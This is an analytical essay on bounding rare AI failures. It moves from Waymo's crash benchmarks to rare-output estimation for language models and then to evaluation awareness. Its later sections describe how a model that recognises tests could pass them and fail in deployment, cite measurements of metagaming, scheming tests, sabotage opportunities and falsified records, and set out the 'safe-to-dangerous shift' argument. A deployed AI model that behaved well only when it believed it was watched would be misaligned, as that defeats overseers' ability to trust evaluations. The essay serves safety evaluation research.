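Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses weighting to set the human benchmark for its cars. Human crash rates differ greatly between places, so a fair benchmark must come from where Waymo's cars drive. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles, for Waymo's driving without a human driver up to June 2026. The last column multiplies the human rate by Waymo's mileage.

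| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 |

The overall human rate is the average of the city rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. Waymo also weights areas within each city in a similar way. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 82%.

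The comparison assumes that, apart from place, little that affects human crash rates differs between Waymo's driving and other people's. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the human benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars do more of their driving then than people do, and too high if they do less. The benchmark also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

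*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, notes that an earlier study found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The estimate has barely changed since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Its percentages imply three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few events, the exact 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about one per 35 million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate.

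Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo's figures also apply only to the kinds of road its cars use. Analysts object that these are all urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways.

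This is strong evidence about average safety, but Waymo could collect it only by putting the cars on the road. The company says it decides whether to release a system based on a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the crash figures to check that argument afterwards.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models are harder to test this way, because nobody has a list of the situations that lead to failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They drew each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt independently from a fixed distribution and asked how often a small model, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular next token. They picked next tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They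 established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

The two importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find words that make the chosen output more likely. They sample those words more often, then weight the results to correct for this. One method adjusts each word separately. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one word at a time, so it can find words that matter only in combination. The second method did better on the larger models.

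Another method estimates the probability of the output without finding any prompt that produces it. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

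Wu and Hilton still see promise in such methods, because importance sampling doesn't work when the search finds no input that causes a failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

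Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often failed in this way on the rarest outputs, returning an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer would not know those probabilities.

One method estimates the probability of a rare output by dividing the event into a series of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of samples reach the first level of closeness to the output, and a tenth of those reach the next, the probability after six levels is one in a million. Each step needs only a moderate number of samples. The method works on the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so it depends on a fitted description of what those activations normally look like.

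When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the artificial pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error safety testers would usually prefer. But neither method provides an upper bound with a stated confidence. The experiments also concern single words from models far smaller than commercial ones, while a real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions.

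### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies commercial models from Anthropic and more realistic behaviours, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Its method uses the fact that a query that seems to produce only refusals may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer.

1. For each query in a test set, measure the probability of a harmful answer, p.
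2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability p of about 1 in 9 million of producing a harmful answer, so −ln p is 16, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of about 1 in 3,000, so −ln p is 8. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p again. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer 1.8% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 should produce one 13.5% of the time. A tester with 1,000 queries might never have seen a harmful answer, but she could still forecast that one query in 100,000 will be dangerous.

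Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sizes and models, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than grading many sampled replies.

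They also found that the total risk can be high even if no query is very dangerous by itself. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

A developer can use these forecasts to anticipate failures she has not yet seen, which she can't do with the 3B/n bound. But the forecasts extrapolate from ten points and are too low a third of the time, so they can't certify safety. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

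### Averages and worst cases

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes systems need a worst-case guarantee, which would cover every input the system might receive. Paul Christiano's argument for retraining on fresh data assumes that no single decision matters much, so it doesn't apply to these systems. Wu and Hilton, whose project Christiano advised, argue that very rare failures matter because a deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and because a change in the inputs may make rare ones common.

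Attackers make the second problem much worse. Suppose a harmful prompt would occur once in a trillion ordinary conversations. If someone discovers and shares it, and it then appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, its weight is 100 million, and no average measured on ordinary traffic can bound the damage.

Failures may also happen together. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each fail on average once in 1,000 days. That could mean about ten scattered failures a day, or no failures for years followed by a day when every copy fails. The average is the same in both cases, but the second could overwhelm any attempt to respond. Tests on independently drawn inputs can't distinguish the two cases.

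A worst-case guarantee would avoid much of the machinery of weighting. If r(x) is the failure rate on input x, and r(x) is at most ε for every x, then

R(Q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) ≤ ε

for every possible target distribution. The tester needs neither weights nor overlap, although r(x) must still be the same in deployment as in the analysis.

The usual reply is that engineers commonly state safety as a probability and society accepts this. Nobody requires a car that can never crash, and Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is a crash rate. It is probably impossible to guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular text, because a model that chooses its words at random gives almost any text some small probability. Even the worst-case guarantee above includes a probability, ε.

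Advocates of probability can add that two components can together achieve a very low failure rate. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, the combined rate is 1 in 10 million. A tester can check them separately, running the model about 30,000 times and the monitor on about 3,000 failures. But collecting 3,000 real failures would take about 30 million uses, so she will probably have to create artificial ones. The monitor may catch those and miss real ones, which is the original problem of distribution shift. In the benchmark of unfamiliar failures described earlier, the best combination of monitors missed more than half.

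Worst-case methods also have serious problems. Adversarial training, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to high-stakes reliability in 2022, searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains the model on them. Wu and Hilton note that a model trained against one kind of search is often still vulnerable to another. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice while missing others that do occur. A search that finds no bad inputs therefore doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

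In principle, a small enough bound on the average failure rate could rule out rare catastrophes. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input and fails on some input x, its average failure rate is at least p(x), the probability of that input. A bound below the smallest p(x) would therefore rule out every failure. Wu and Hilton suggest a similar approach, using a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything that might occur in deployment. For 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, all equally likely, the bound would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁰. Testing can't establish a bound that small, so doing so would require analyzing the model's internal structure. The experiments so far go down only to 10⁻⁹.

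### What evidence would decide

Whether a bound on the average is enough depends partly on how much harm a failure could do. If the worst plausible failure would do limited, repairable damage, the developer can multiply the failure rate by the number of uses and the damage per failure, then compare the total with the benefits. If a single failure could be irreversible, she has to show that the expected number of failures over the whole deployment is far below one. The earlier table suggests that ordinary testing can rarely show this for a widely used system.

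Whether a bound on the average can rule out rare catastrophes also depends on whether attackers can find rare failures and repeat them. Developers could measure this by recording how often each known harmful prompt appears before and after its publication. If publication makes a prompt a thousand times more frequent, a bound based on earlier traffic should allow for at least that large an increase.

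Researchers could test the estimation methods by planting harmless failures in a model. One team would train it to produce a meaningless phrase in rare situations, at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. Another team, without knowing the situations or the rates, would issue 95% upper bounds from a limited number of tests. If the bounds held about 95% of the time across many kinds of planted failure, and were low enough to be useful, that would support the probabilistic approach. If most of the errors came from situations the second team never thought to sample, that would support the demand for methods that don't depend on finding failures. Those methods should be tested on the same planted failures, since a single failure that violates a proposed worst-case guarantee proves it wrong.

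## What if the model can tell a test from deployment?

The failures discussed so far depend on the kind of input, and the tester's difficulty is sampling enough of each kind. But a model may also respond to the difference between a test and real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, which can mean either a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its stated belief that it is. If the model fails only in real use, the test records no failures, and weighting can't correct the results because it only changes how much each recorded failure counts.

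### Failures that no test contains

Let A be a set of inputs that occur in deployment but never in testing, and let u be its share of deployment. Suppose the model fails on every input in A and on no other input. Then, for n tests:

1. Weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · L(x_i, y_i) = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · 0 = 0.
2. R(Q) = Σ q(x) · 1, summed over the inputs in A, = u.

The first line holds for any weights and any number of tests. The sample variance is also zero, so an empirical Bernstein bound falls towards zero as the tester adds tests, whatever u is.

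Covariate shift can hold throughout this example, but overlap fails because p(x) is zero on A, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined there. The earlier bound for incomplete overlap, which adds the uncovered share of deployment, u, to the estimate, gives exactly the right answer here, but a tester needs to know u to use it. If the model can recognise all real use, u is 100%.

A little overlap hardly helps. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, considers a model that behaves differently on certain "trigger" inputs, which make up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of deployment. Let L be the difference in failure rate between trigger inputs and the rest. The tester doesn't know whether she has this model or a safe one that behaves identically on all other inputs. However she turns m test results into an estimate, her expected error for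 at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up 10% of deployment inputs and one in a million test inputs, and the model fails on every trigger and on nothing else. The weight on a trigger is then 100,000, which is finite, so overlap holds. But 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of containing no trigger, and Srivastava's bound gives a minimum error of about 2.5 percentage points. If ε is zero, the second factor is 1 for every m, so more tests don't lower the bound. The constant in the bound is also cautious. When ε is zero, this model and one that never fails give identical test results, but their true failure rates are 10% and 0, so any single estimate is at least 5 points away from one of them.

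The proof does not require the model to have a motive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

### How much worse deployment can be

The tester may be unable to estimate the failures she has missed, but she can try to bound them using the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Let r(x) be the failure rate on input x, where x includes everything the model sees, and assume r is the same in testing and deployment.

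1. R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · r(x).
2. Each r(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when r(x) is 1 wherever q(x) exceeds p(x) and 0 everywhere else.
3. The sum is then the total amount by which q exceeds p, which is TV.

Therefore R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV. Reversing the signs in the same argument gives R(Q) ≥ R(P) − TV. The bound doesn't require weights or overlap between P and Q. The worst case in step 2 is a model that fails on exactly the inputs that are more common in deployment than in testing, so a tester worried about evaluation awareness can't dismiss the bound as too pessimistic.

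TV also determines how well any classifier can tell the two distributions apart. Pool equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, and let a be the accuracy of the best possible domain classifier. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the standard result that this classifier's error rate is ½ − ½TV, which means that

TV = 2a − 1.

If the best accuracy is 50.5%, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point between testing and deployment. If it is 99%, the limit is 98 points, so a model that never failed in testing could fail 98% of the time in deployment.

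Even the first figure is too high where failures must be very rare. To limit the rise to one in a million, the tester would have to know that no classifier could be more than 50.00005% accurate.

High accuracy in telling test from deployment also means that the two distributions overlap little. D'Amour and colleagues proved that if every input has a probability between η and 1 − η of belonging to either group, no classifier can have an accuracy above 1 − η. An accuracy of 99% therefore implies that some inputs are at least about 99 times as common in one distribution as in the other, and perfect accuracy implies that the distributions do not overlap at all.

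The bound is lower if failure rates vary little between inputs. The failure rate changes between testing and deployment by at most TV multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates, by the same reasoning as in Lou and Luo's bound on the error from wrong weights. If a model recognises every test but behaves the same way everywhere, TV is 1 and its failure rate doesn't change.

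### Why a weak classifier proves little

No tester has the best possible classifier, so the accuracy of the one she has gives only a *lower* bound on TV. A certificate needs an upper bound. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows how to attach a confidence level to such lower bounds and gives an example of how easily a classifier can appear to find no difference between two distributions.

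They drew 10,000 points from each of two distributions with 12 features. The distributions were the same except that 1% of the second came from a different source. Their classifier estimated the probability that each point belonged to the second distribution. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it was right 49.9% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second distribution and 13 from the first, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A tester who looked only at the accuracy with the usual cut-off would have missed a difference large enough to hide a failure rate of almost 1%.

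A stronger model may also find differences that a weaker one misses. Suppose today's model can tell tests from deployment with 50.5% accuracy and next year's can do so with 80% accuracy. The true TV was then at least 60 points all along, and the first measurement did not rule that out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size.

That study also tested six open-weight models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In each model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen test prompt and deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. This alone implies that TV between the two sets of prompts was at least 22 points. The models therefore represented some difference between the sets internally, but this doesn't establish that the difference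 affected their behaviour.

### OpenAI's measurements

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness as part of their work on deployment simulation. They compared real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional evaluations, all with responses from GPT-5.2. They used three measures:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test.
- A monitor looked for explicit statements in the model's reasoning that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.
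- Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task itself.

The table shows the share of transcripts that each measure flagged. The scheming tests check for covert misbehaviour, the reward-hacking tests check for cheating on tasks, and SWE-Bench is a public coding benchmark.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
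|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests. The total variation distance between any of these evaluations and real traffic is therefore at least about 93 percentage points, apart from sampling error. A model that failed only on transcripts the detector classified as real use would pass nearly all of these tests and fail on about 95% of deployment traffic.

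Simulated deployment did far better. It differed from real traffic by only 0.26 points, but that is about four standard errors if the transcripts count as independent draws, so the detector probably picked up a real difference. If the detector were the best possible classifier, the failure rate could rise by only about a quarter of a point, but nobody has shown that it is. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge each transcript, which is a weaker test than training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples from both sources.

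Their tool-simulation experiment has a similar limitation. With the best simulator, the judge, based on GPT-5.4, correctly identified the real continuation 50.5% of the time. If no judge could do better, TV between real and simulated continuations of the same task would be at most 1 point. The researchers tried to strengthen the judge by having AI agents improve its instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. But the judge was still an older model than the one under test, GPT-5.5, which produced the simulated continuations.

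These rates also do not measure whether the model would behave differently if it recognised a test. They are averages, so they give little information about a rare kind of deployment input that the simulation never reproduces. In the chat experiment, GPT-5.2 replied to conversations from its own deployment, so the comparison does not cover any change in users or tools that a new release would bring.

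The second column of figures shows why a developer shouldn't rely on what a model says about being tested. On SWE-Bench, which measures coding ability rather than alignment, the detector recognised every transcript as a test, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer language model, uses the model's statements about being tested to compare safety tests with deployment traffic. Apart from a set of jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as in normal use. The report treats a high rate as a sign of unrealistic tests, but cautions that a low rate is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

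### An independent measurement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar comparison on coding agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks and reran them in a simulated environment, with another model playing the user and the tools. Then they showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

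Most models did worse than chance. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Souly and colleagues call this near chance, which is a fair description of how realistic the simulated sessions are, but it gives only a weak bound on the difference in failure rates. Even if no classifier could do better than 62%, the failure rate could be up to 24 points higher in real sessions than in simulated ones.

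Their design separates two reasons a test might look like a test. The environment may be unrealistic, or users may rarely set that kind of task. On ordinary tasks, only the environment differed. The tests that mattered most for safety gave the model opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, and all the models they compared still rated these as more test-like than real sessions. Better simulation can't remove this difference if nobody gives the model such work in deployment. If deployment did include the same tasks, any suspicion they aroused would arise there too, and the test could still be representative.

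They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of scenarios without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat the absence of sabotage as initial evidence of safety, but acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that does tend to sabotage.

### From recognising a test to behaving differently

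Total variation limits how much a model's failure rate could change, but evidence about the actual change is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models that measured the "compliance gap", the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it doesn't. Only five had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites a study that found stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

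*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments on scheming tests in which a model's reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning could increase it. A developer who ran the tests only with that reasoning intact would have underestimated the failure rate.

Training can also increase this kind of reasoning without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the company's earlier model o3 at several points in its training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of training meant only to improve its capabilities.

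The results from later in training are harder to interpret. In one test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that stretch and release. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to put its reasoning about oversight into words. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. A tester who sees only the 0.7% rate can't assume it will hold in deployment.

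### A test must be safe

A more general argument suggests that testers can never remove the difference entirely. It appears in a pair of posts on AI safety forums, which call the problem the "safe-to-dangerous shift":

1. Before release, the developer doesn't know whether the model is safe, so a test has to limit the harm it can do.
2. To be useful in deployment, the model must be able to affect the world, and so it must be able to do some harm.
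3. Tests and deployment therefore always differ in how much harm is possible.
4. If a model can detect this difference and fails only where harm is possible, it will pass every safe test.

The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness. The developer would have to deploy a new model to measure directly how well it recognises deployment. She could build an artificial "deployment" and compare it with an artificial "test", but if both are safe, the comparison only measures how well the model distinguishes one kind of test from another.

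Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, at least for systems that act on their own. Step 4 depends on whether the difference in possible harm shows up in the model's inputs. For a single chat reply, it doesn't have to. Deployment simulation can give the model exactly the text a user once sent, and any harm would come after the reply, so the model would have no difference to respond to. But an agent that takes hundreds of actions receives new inputs that depend on what its earlier actions did, so a safe imitation of deployment has to be accurate at every step.

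One reply to the argument is that actual models may not be able to detect the difference, and the 2025 evidence gives this some support. *Xeno-Interpretability* recounts that frontier models could tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. The AISI results on ordinary coding tasks also support this reply. But these findings concern particular models, and developers have since released stronger ones, so each new model needs its own measurement.

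The second of the two posts, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, proposes to bound the difference empirically. Since an untrusted model can't safely explore a dangerous environment, trusted people would do so instead:

1. Build a stand-in for the test and a stand-in for deployment. The second gives real access to tools and the internet, so harm is possible there.
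2. Have a team of human experts, with help from AI, work in both and try to tell which is which.
3. Train a classifier on labelled transcripts of their work, starting from the model under test, because it may notice patterns in text that people miss.
4. If neither the team nor the classifier can tell the two apart, conclude that a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

This is a better basis for an upper bound than asking an older model, because the team is trying hard and the model would find it difficult to resist the training in step 3. It would also take a lot of work. Even if the team did no better than guessing, it would have to judge about 27,000 sessions before the tester could be 95% confident that the team's true accuracy was below 50.5%, which would limit the rise in failures to 1 percentage point. That limit still assumes that the model can't tell tests from deployment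 better than the team can.

The post acknowledges that this assumption is the main gap. A model might use its skill with text to decide what to investigate, while the classifier is given only what people chose to investigate. The stand-ins may also differ from the real test and deployment. The proposal doesn't extend to models well above human ability, and even if it succeeded, it would remove only one of the ways a model could pass its tests and still be unsafe.

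A commenter on the post objected that in a high-stakes setting, one failure may be enough to cause serious harm, and testers can't tell from a much smaller number of tests how unmistakably real the most extreme of a billion deployment inputs will look to the model. The total variation bound has the same weakness, since inputs too rare to raise TV noticeably can still occur many times in a large deployment.

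The post partly anticipates this, arguing that testers don't have to imitate every kind of deployment input as long as they randomly choose which kinds to imitate and the model can't know which they chose. That would help with any kind of input testers can imitate safely, but the model's behaviour in tests provides no direct evidence about how it would handle the rest.
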